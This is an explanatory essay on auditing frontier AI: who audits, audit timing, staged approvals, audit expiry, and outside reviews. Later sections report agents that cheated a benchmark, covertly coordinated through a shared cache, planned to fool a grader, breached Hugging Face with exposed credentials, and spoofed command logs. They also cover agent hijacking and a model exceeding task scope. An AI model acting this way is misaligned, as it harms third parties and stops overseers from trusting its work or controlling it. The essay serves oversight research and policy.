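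Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these factors were high, as in aviation and nuclear power. Private firms did more where there were many products to check and the tests were routine. Radio devices, for example, are too numerous for one government agency to test, and a faulty one usually does limited harm.

The researchers propose three steps for choosing an auditor. A government should first ask whether the audit is critical, meaning that the risks are serious or poorly understood, or that the auditor must see sensitive information. It should then ask who has the necessary skills and capacity, or could build them efficiently. Finally, it should choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

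For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. For example, an official with a security clearance could examine how well an unrestricted model helps with biological weapons. Private auditors could check governance and information security, and run black-box tests, under public supervision. This division is sensible because private firms already have experience with security and management audits in other industries, while a leaked test of weapons knowledge could do harm.

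The evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe who does the auditing in each industry but don't measure how well the audits work. They assume that effective regimes match the conditions of their industries, which nine cases can't establish. Some of their measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to estimate public concern. A public regime can also depend heavily on the company it oversees. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety work on Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

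Staffing is another obstacle. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field is roughly that size today, so two such jurisdictions could need more people than it has. For the next few years, a public body could more realistically choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and repeat some of their work, while keeping a smaller team for the most sensitive tests.

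Public auditors would have interests too. A government may be a large customer of the companies it examines, or want them to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act exclude risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. An auditor using either definition could therefore leave out even a large danger from a model's lawful military use.

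## How does the timing of an audit limit what it can change?

An auditor with the power to stop a release can still arrive too late for that power to do much good. Suppose a developer plans to train a general-purpose model on text that includes thousands of virology papers. An auditor who reads the plan can recommend leaving out the most dangerous papers, which would take a few days' work. At that stage, though, nobody knows whether the model would learn anything harmful from them. Six months later, tests on the finished model provide much better evidence, but removing the papers then means retraining the model. If the developer has already published the weights, retraining won't change the copies other people have saved.

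An early audit therefore has little evidence and many options, while a late audit has more evidence and fewer options.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can still control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Those that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

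The main objection is that the dilemma is real but much less disabling than it sounds. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control over the past few decades. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way, so regulators can predict what a new factory's waste will do without understanding everything about the factory. People know less about how a rare nuclear or aviation disaster might unfold, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment, and almost nobody opposes strict precautions.

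Parson accepts that a good safety record may partly reflect luck. He also considers AI one of the harder cases, because the term covers so many activities that rules can easily miss their target. But training the most advanced models is a narrower activity, and few companies do it. In that respect it resembles nuclear power more than AI in general does, at least until a developer publishes the weights.

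Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions with a low *control cost*, his term for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. He warned about technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, all of which apply to a frontier training run. Genus and Stirling also report a criticism that his division between early and late is too simple, because people can learn about a technology and redirect it while it is still being developed. For an AI audit, that middle period includes training and internal use.

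### What an audit is worth at three moments

A simple model illustrates the trade-off more exactly. Its numbers are hypothetical because nobody has measured these quantities for AI audits.

Suppose a system has a serious flaw with probability p, and the flaw would cause a loss L. If the flaw is there, an audit finds it with probability d. A fix at that stage avoids a share r of the loss and costs c, which corresponds to Collingridge's control cost. The audit's expected value is

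p · d · (r·L − c).

The table uses p = 0.2 and L = 100. The last two columns assume that the developer would bear only 20 of the 100, and users and strangers the rest.

| When the audit takes place | d | r | c | Value to society | Loss the developer avoids by fixing the flaw | Does the developer fix it voluntarily? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At design | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 5.9 | 20 | Yes |
| Before release | 0.7 | 0.6 | 20 | 5.6 | 12 | No |
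| After release | 0.9 | 0.2 | 15 | 0.9 | 4 | No |

At the design stage, auditors find the flaw only 30% of the time, but fixing it costs only 2 and prevents the whole loss of 100, so the audit's value is 0.2 × 0.3 × (100 − 2) = 5.88. Before release, they find it 70% of the time, but the fix is expensive and prevents only 60% of the loss. After release, they nearly always find it, but most of the harm has already happened.

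The first two values are too close to support a general rule that earlier is better. If the design auditors found the flaw 28% of the time instead of 30%, their audit would be worth 5.5, slightly less than the audit before release. Doing all three audits would be worth about 10, of which the audit after release would contribute only about 0.2. This assumes that each audit has its stated chance of finding whatever the earlier ones missed.

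These values hold only if someone fixes the flaw whenever the fix would benefit society. At design, the developer has reason to fix it, because spending 2 saves it 20. Before release, spending 20 would save society 60 but save the developer only 12, so the developer would rather release the system with the flaw. The audit then achieves nothing unless someone has the power to compel a fix. A fine of more than 8 for releasing a system with a known flaw would be enough, and so would a liability rule that made the developer bear more than a third of the loss. After release, the developer would choose to fix the flaw only if it had to bear more than three quarters of the loss.

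The model leaves out the cost of the audit and of false alarms. Design auditors have little evidence to work from, so they may demand fixes for problems that don't exist, although each unnecessary fix costs only 2 at that stage, compared with 20 before release. The model also assumes the flaw is present from the start, whereas many flaws first appear during training or after a later change. Finally, it leaves out deterrence. The factories in Gujarat cut their pollution when audits became more honest, and a developer that expects a serious audit may likewise take more care before the auditor arrives.

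The assumption that auditors get better at finding flaws as time passes may also be too optimistic. Parson describes research on fisheries, where people who profit from larger catches push for the most favourable reading of uncertain evidence, which leads to overfishing. A developer with a launch date has a similar motive. If managers persuade themselves and the auditor that an ambiguous test result is harmless, the chance of recognising the flaw before release could be well below 70%.

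### What a finding can still alter

Before a project starts, the developer can easily change its purpose or abandon it. The auditor has no system to test, but can study similar ones. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge thought knowledge of similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes, even if they knew little about the new technology. For example, before anyone writes code for software to detect welfare fraud, an auditor can review the plan and ask how the software would avoid the problems of Amsterdam's Smart Check.

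While the developer is choosing data and a design, it can still remove harmful material, such as virology papers, from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective as defences added after training at stopping people from retraining a model for harmful uses, though it may also weaken useful abilities. At this stage, an auditor can also make later audits possible by asking the developer to keep detailed logs and save checkpoints during training, since nobody can fully reconstruct them afterwards.

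During training, an audit can still affect whether the developer continues, adjusts or stops the run. If auditors find a serious problem in a checkpoint a quarter of the way through a $200 million run, stopping saves $150 million. The evidence may be stronger by the end of the run, but the company then has no training costs left to save and a finished product that could earn money, so it has more commercial reason not to act.

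Once staff start using the model, an auditor can recommend narrower permissions, closer monitoring or a ban on certain tasks. But withdrawing the model later won't remove the code it has written or its influence on a successor trained with its help. Outsiders may not know that internal use has begun. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore includes among its priorities secure ways for outside authorities to learn when internal deployments cross regulatory thresholds.

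An audit just before release can change who gets the model, which filters are applied and how quickly access expands. It has much less influence over what the model can do. If tests show that the model learned dangerous virology, the developer can block requests on the subject or allow them only from vetted laboratories. Both measures reduce the risk from customers, but the knowledge remains in the weights, so anyone who stole them could still use it.

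Later changes to an AI system give auditors back some of the opportunities they had early on. Suppose a company wants to connect its two-year-old model to a service that orders laboratory supplies. The connection is still only planned, so an auditor who hears about it now can recommend a spending limit, human approval for each order, or no connection at all. If the auditor hears about it a year later, customers may have built their own products around the feature and will object to losing it.

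When a developer withdraws a model, the remaining choices are when to shut it down and what evidence to keep. A hospital that relies on a hosted model may need months to replace it, so an abrupt shutdown could do harm. An auditor can check that the developer has switched the model off and has stored the weights and logs securely in case an incident needs investigating, but neither check can recover a copy that has already left the company.

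### The ladder of access decisions

Developers often widen access step by step. The table shows what a developer can take back at each step.

| Who may use the model | What the developer can reverse | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Accounts and permissions | Work the model has already done, including work on its successor |
| Selected partners | Their access | What partners have learned, and copies of the model's answers |
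| The public, through a hosted service | Access for everyone; a fix can reach all users at once | Harm already done, and imitations trained on the model's answers |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Copies on hosting sites that agree to remove them | Copies people have saved or modified |

A developer can withdraw access at any of the first three steps, even if it can't undo the consequences, but it can't fully withdraw published weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters many casual users but not determined ones who already have a copy or can find one elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. Other companies' products that use the model also have its flaws.

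Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without downloading it. This gives customers more power to change the model's behaviour, so an auditor should test what they could do with it. But the developer can still shut the service down. In the most open kind of release, a developer can publish the training data and code as well as the weights.

Publishing the weights also lets many more people examine the model. Independent researchers can run tests that a company might never have allowed, and may find both flaws and useful applications. In the value formula, publication raises d but pushes r towards zero. A researcher who discovers a dangerous ability a month after publication can warn governments and other developers, but can't recall the published weights.

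Open weights have advantages well beyond audits. Bengio and colleagues mention people with little money who adapt models to minority languages, and users who keep sensitive data on their own machines. These benefits may outweigh the added risk if a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. To find out whether it is that capable, an auditor needs to test it with its safeguards removed before the developer publishes the weights.

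OpenAI ran a test of this kind on its gpt-oss models, whose weights it published in August 2025. It reported that versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its high capability thresholds. A failed attempt to draw out an ability doesn't rule out that someone else will succeed, and Bengio and colleagues caution that such safeguards are still hard to evaluate reliably.

Developers can also argue that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available. This comparison, known as *marginal risk*, is sensible for a single release but can mislead over several. If each of five releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before, each increase may seem small, but the total risk ends up about 61% higher than at the start (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest rival.

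*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers tie each release decision to concrete, testable safety criteria and hold back a model that doesn't meet them. This makes sense if the criteria get stricter with each step towards publishing the model's weights. A company can give partners access on fairly weak evidence because it can quickly cut them off. It needs stronger evidence before publishing weights, since it can't recall them afterwards.

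Theft can take a model out of its developer's control even if the developer never decided to release it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. An auditor examining a model that only staff may use should therefore check whether its security is adequate for the damage the model could do if anyone could use it.

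Even if a company successfully withdraws a hosted model because of a dangerous ability, another developer may release an open-weight model with the same ability within months. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. The withdrawal still prevents harm in the meantime and gives governments and other companies a chance to prepare.

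### Hold points in nuclear power and medicine

A *hold point* is a stage that work may not pass until a named reviewer agrees. It allows time to gather evidence before the next step makes a mistake more serious. Stein and colleagues recommend that AI developers decide before an audit how they will respond to particular results. This is good advice for a hold point, because otherwise the reviewer's decision may become a negotiation as the launch approaches.

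Nuclear regulators have long divided approval into stages. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. In Britain, the regulator can specify stages of construction and commissioning that an operator may not begin without its consent. Staged approval lets a reviewer inspect a weld before concrete covers it, or see a cooling system tested before the reactor is fuelled.

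Stages don't remove the dilemma, as the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, illustrates. The island's geography was known before construction began, but American regulators started to require detailed evacuation plans only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when Shoreham was already well under way. In 1983 the county government decided that residents could not evacuate safely in an accident, and the state government backed it. The owner spent about $6 billion on the plant but never operated it commercially, so acting on the evacuation problem this late cost almost the entire investment.

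Parson counts nuclear power as a success in managing risk. The Three Mile Island accident was the only large-scale failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, and the projected number of deaths from its radiation is zero. He attributes this success to several layers of protection, competent operators and broad support for strict controls, so the safety record isn't evidence that hold points alone work.

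Drug regulators use stages to limit how many people face a poorly understood risk. Companies usually test a new medicine first on a few dozen volunteers, then on up to a few hundred patients, and then on hundreds or thousands. Regulators can halt a trial if the results look dangerous.

A staged AI release follows the same logic, but its early stages are less informative about misuse. Volunteers in a drug trial can reveal a common side effect by taking the drug, whereas a hundred trusted partners can't show how attackers will use a model if none of them is an attacker. The developer needs red-teamers to play the attackers, and they may behave differently from real criminals.

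Drug trials miss rare harms, just as a limited number of tests can miss rare failures in an AI system. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval and can order a withdrawal. This works for drugs because patients need new supplies, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after the model is withdrawn.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a change that escaped full review

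A hold point works only if reviewers learn about changes made after their review. Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Bellamy (2019) summarises the findings of an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft. During flight testing, Boeing added low-speed values to the table that determined how MCAS responded. The panel concluded that the evaluation of worst-case scenarios, including failures in the data on the wings' angle to the oncoming air, was inadequate.

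According to Bellamy, the panel also found that Boeing's engineers did not consider the software "new or novel". Regulators generally examine new features more closely than familiar ones, so a company that decides what counts as new also influences how much scrutiny it gets.

The FAA was poorly placed to correct the mistake. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) describes the panel's finding that the agency knew too little about what MCAS did, and was too little involved, to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

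A congressional investigation blamed the Boeing 737 MAX's two fatal crashes on faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). After the crashes, regulators could at least ground every 737 MAX until Boeing had changed the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) also recommended ways to improve future certifications. Late reviews can't prevent the harm that prompted them, but they can often change how people review the next system.

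The AI equivalent would be if an auditor approved a model that can only answer questions, and the developer then gave it permission to run code during final testing. The worst thing the system could do would change, even if its name and weights stayed the same. To catch this, the auditor needs to see the developer's record of changes instead of relying on the developer to announce the ones it considers important.

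### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers can calculate much of how a reactor will behave before building it, but AI developers can't predict a model's behavior nearly as well before training it. A training plan specifies the data and computing power, but not everything the finished model will be able to do. A reviewer of a "construction permit" for a training run could assess the run's purpose, security and monitoring, but could not establish that the model's abilities will be safe.

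Developers can partly fill this gap by extrapolating from smaller models and testing checkpoints. An AI hold point might come after the developer has used a set amount of computing power, or when a checkpoint reaches a set score. Altman and Brockman's proposal to require proof of adequate safeguards before each new level of capability follows this approach. This approach works only if the measure rises before the dangerous ability appears. Otherwise, a developer that tests every two weeks could pass the threshold and train for another 13 days before anyone noticed.

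Even good test results from a checkpoint of an unfinished model may no longer apply after further training, which can give the model new abilities or change its behaviour. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients in the third phase normally take the same active substance as volunteers in the first, so evidence from the earlier phases still applies. An AI developer can rerun automated tests on each version of a model, but laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for each one.

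Released AI systems also change far more often than aircraft or reactors, and a company may alter a chatbot every week. If each change needed a month-long full review, changes would soon pile up, and the company could not quickly fix a security hole. But letting every change through without review would repeat the mistake made with MCAS, so auditors need a way to tell which changes matter.

### Audits that expire

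Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes. They recommend three kinds:

- *Periodic audits*, perhaps once or twice a year, would examine slow-moving matters such as governance, safety culture and the company's security.
- *Event-triggered audits* would follow a training run, a release, further training or a serious incident.
- *Continuous automated monitoring* would watch for fast changes in how the system behaves, how the company has configured it and how people use it.

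A lead auditor would combine the results. A conclusion would lapse after a material change. Other industries already have similar rules. Brundage and colleagues note that companies with information-security certificates must maintain their controls between audits, and that aviation organisations must seek an amended approval if changes mean they no longer meet the requirements.

A yearly audit isn't enough by itself because the system can change between audits. Suppose a developer changes its system every week, and each change has a 2% chance of undermining the last audit's conclusion. The chance that the conclusion still holds is about 50% after 34 weeks and about 35% after 52 weeks (0.98^52).

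Now suppose the auditor's software screens every change and sends nine out of ten of the material ones for review. The chance that a material change goes unexamined during the year falls to about 10%. If the software also flags one in ten of the harmless changes, the auditor has about six reviews a year instead of 52. These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how even imperfect screening can save a great deal of work. With a poor screening rule that caught only half of the material changes, about 41% of such audits would be out of date by the end of the year.

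Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certification, such as how large an increase in capability is enough. If a review were required only when a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities rose five points above the previous version's, a company could make ten changes that each added one point without triggering a review. The rule should instead compare the current system with the one the auditor examined. It should also cover new tools and permissions, which can make a system more dangerous without changing its score on any test.

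Laws mostly require audits at fixed intervals, as Illinois does with its annual audits. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce because everyone can see whether a company has missed a deadline. But a developer could release a model a week after its annual audit and replace it before the next one. The EU's rules for high-risk systems handle this better because they require a new assessment after a substantial change, though someone still has to decide which changes are substantial.

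The expiry of an audit conclusion should also have a consequence, because otherwise customers may go on relying on an old certificate. But if the company has to withdraw the system immediately, it may put off a useful security patch to protect its certificate, and an outage could harm people who depend on the service. A better rule would let the company install an urgent fix at once, mark the certificate as under review, and give the auditor a fixed time to examine the change. A major new capability should be reviewed before release, because the company can usually wait and users don't yet depend on it.

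Continuous monitoring also has drawbacks. The auditor may need access to private conversations or depend on the developer's software to summarise them. Reviewers who see too many false alarms can start to ignore warnings. Specialists are also scarce. If each of the six yearly reviews took three people two weeks, one developer would need 36 person-weeks of work on top of its periodic audits. Auditors who spend that much time with the same company may also grow sympathetic to its staff. A regulator might want to rotate them, although a new team would need time to learn the system.

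Rules for triggering a review will need to change as people learn which changes matter. Parson argues that regulators acting under deep uncertainty must be able to tighten or loosen controls in response to experience, which means giving technical experts more authority than they usually have. He recognises that this creates accountability problems, because the experts would make some decisions that now belong to legislators. Legislators could limit the problem by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves and leaving the experts to decide which changes call for a new audit. The experts should also publish their reasons whenever they change a trigger, since a developer that has just failed an audit would have a strong motive to lobby for a looser trigger.

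## What have outside reviews of frontier developers changed, and on whose terms?

Most outside reviews of frontier models have come just before release. OpenAI has let independent evaluators test early checkpoints since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. For GPT-5, more than two years later, evaluators looked for deception and resistance to oversight, and tested how well the model could hack, plan laboratory work and carry out long tasks alone. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, that the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model, and that they had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for release.

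Early access did not always give reviewers enough time. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with o3 and the smaller o4-mini than with earlier models such as o1. METR noticed that o3 tended to cheat on tests, and expected that more work would have produced higher scores. It added that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk. OpenAI rejected suggestions that it was compromising on safety.

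Testers also usually need the developer's permission. In the list of assessments that accompanies *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR marks its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. It assessed the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, which was possible because anyone can download the models' weights.

### Repairs before and after launch

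The clearest effects of this testing are repairs to particular flaws. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities. The team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

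OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day of the reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. It could fix them quickly because it hosts the product itself. But CAISI didn't find them in time for the launch. According to OpenAI, the CAISI team used its early access to learn how the system was built, then red-teamed the product after its release. TMCnet, however, reports that CAISI tested both before and after release.

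The UK AI Security Institute had deeper access that year, when it examined the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and monitoring models whose written reasoning the testers could read. The two sides met weekly. TMCnet reports that the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and that the company responded by changing how it enforced its policies, re-engineering parts of the system and in some cases retraining models. The retraining shows that testers who arrive early enough can affect the model as well as the filters around it.

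All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, and the company chose which successes to describe. It is still fairly good evidence that the tests mattered, since each finding concerned a specific flaw that OpenAI then had to deal with. It is much weaker evidence about whether outsiders influenced the bigger decision to release the product.

That influence is hard to trace in the case of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began rolling the model out on 3 September 2026, and the UK institute published its report on 28 September. The publication date doesn't show whether the review came in time to matter, because if the institute worked with OpenAI as it had the year before, the company would have heard about problems well before the public did. Findings that reached OpenAI in August could have shaped the safeguards and the choice of first users, but by mid-September the company could only have made repairs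 or withdrawn the model. Institutes could make this easy to judge by publishing the date on which the developer received each important finding.

Outsiders seem to have played no direct part in OpenAI's decision that same month to shelve the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The evidence came from internal tests in which, as ITPro puts it, the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. Public attention may have made the decision easier, because OpenAI was by then answering for what its agents had done in July.

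### The breach of Hugging Face

The July incident began when OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym in early July 2026. In this benchmark, an agent must break into software through a specified vulnerability and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that between 30% and 40% of the targets are impossible to break into as specified. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

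OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal repository, Artifactory, and could see traces of each other's activity in its cache (a store of recently used files). On the evening of 8 July, one agent started leaving messages there by creating folders with long names. More than 50 others joined within hours, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July.

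*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had worked out the code that generated the flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. They didn't use this cheat because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag by cheating. They then spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

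One agent directed much of this work, handing out hundreds of assignments. It had "recruiters" persuade agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but teach the group something. The agents also looked for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it found that it could upload a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own code on the company's servers.

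About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR counted 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that it was outside their task and unethical, but went ahead to help the group. At least one refused, calling the activity malicious.

An audit just before release would have missed nearly all of this. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release, so no release date would have triggered a review. The remaining 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which outsiders had examined. METR dates its assessment 26 June. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates its comparison of the model with earlier ones and with pre-release checkpoints to 9 July, the day after the message board appeared. OpenAI had also switched off the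 filters that block hacking requests.

Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. METR's report supports this, as several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. A reviewer who could read training transcripts in May or June might have seen the behaviour forming, but would have needed to pick the right transcripts from an enormous number and recognise odd folder names as conversation.

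METR, an outside reviewer, had issued a general warning in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to run on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, though they couldn't have made such an operation hard to shut down. Seven weeks later, hundreds of agents were coordinating an unauthorised attack. The report had identified the right danger but not which repository OpenAI needed to lock down, and nobody outside the company could order it to look.

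### Six days at OpenAI

After the breach became public, OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They first planned to stay for two days, from 29 to 31 July. For that visit and a second one on 5 and 6 August, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The researchers pointed out that this left gaps. OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, using the much simpler rule of selecting any run that had touched the main message board.

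The researchers then checked whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the results, they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This test takes little effort, and any auditor can use it when the audited company supplies the records, provided the two sets of records come from different places.

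OpenAI agreed to seven questions. Six covered which models were involved, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. Several matters were out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the company's plans to put things right.

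The Decoder reports that METR has separately set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require. METR's six days at OpenAI met some of those requirements.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated the main model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either |
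| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with a little activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for earlier incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

The missing training data matters most for preventing a repeat. The investigators described a group of agents that helped one another cheat, and one researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. Without that data, they couldn't find out whether the training had caused the behaviour.

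They also couldn't say whether July was typical. METR had said an investigation should ask whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, but OpenAI's terms left that question out. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

### Auditing agents with agents

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use and raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. METR says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without this help.

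The analysis had serious faults. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The analysts were also copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. Checking their work was difficult because they produced well over a thousand pages, and the original messages made little sense without much context.

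The logs could also be wrong, because some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it noticed were small tests. In one, an agent appeared to ask the computer to print "REAL", but the computer returned "SPOOFTEST". More skilful tampering would have been harder to spot. Auditors of AI agents now have to consider whether the agents altered the records, much as company auditors consider whether managers did.

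### What the investigation changed

The investigation established much of what is publicly known about the breach, including how many agents took part, how they communicated and what they were trying to achieve. OpenAI's own report drew partly on the investigation. The investigation's effect on OpenAI's systems is much less clear. The company had already deactivated the main model, and its repairs were out of scope, so the investigators could not recommend changes in their findings or check that the repairs worked.

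In addition to its right to redact the report, OpenAI limited the investigators to publishing 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

METR also says that it depends on good relations with developers and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected its judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to think the findings are wrong, but even an unpaid investigator has a motive to be lenient if it needs developers to invite it in.

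One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, blamed OpenAI, not the researchers, for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and a law requiring companies to admit them after serious incidents. METR took a more favourable view of the precedent and praised OpenAI's openness in answering questions and supplying more data. Both views can be right, since OpenAI was more open than it had to be and the next company to have such an incident could decline.

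The larger consequence was political. On 12 September, Sam Altman responded to the concern about safety by promising to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, which he described as "employee-like access", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The promise moved the debate from whether outsiders should work inside the companies to what they could see there and what they could publish.

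### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, based on unnamed sources, said that as of 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. It said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

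Trade secrets are a difficulty here because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and important to safety. For example, how a company trained its agents to cooperate might be valuable to a competitor and also explain why the agents attacked someone. The proposed ban on working at two companies would also have a drawback, because the field has so few specialists.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators until the two sides knew each other better. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters had also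 seen a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An evaluator's freedom to publish under such a contract depends largely on who decides what is confidential.

Evaluators had already set out their minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reports that evaluators have also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

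Anthropic's first choice did not meet that last condition. In September it named Faculty, the specialist AI arm of its business partner Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Faculty may well do honest and competent work, but in a harsh report it would be criticising a paying client and business partner, which is why the evaluators wanted a rule.

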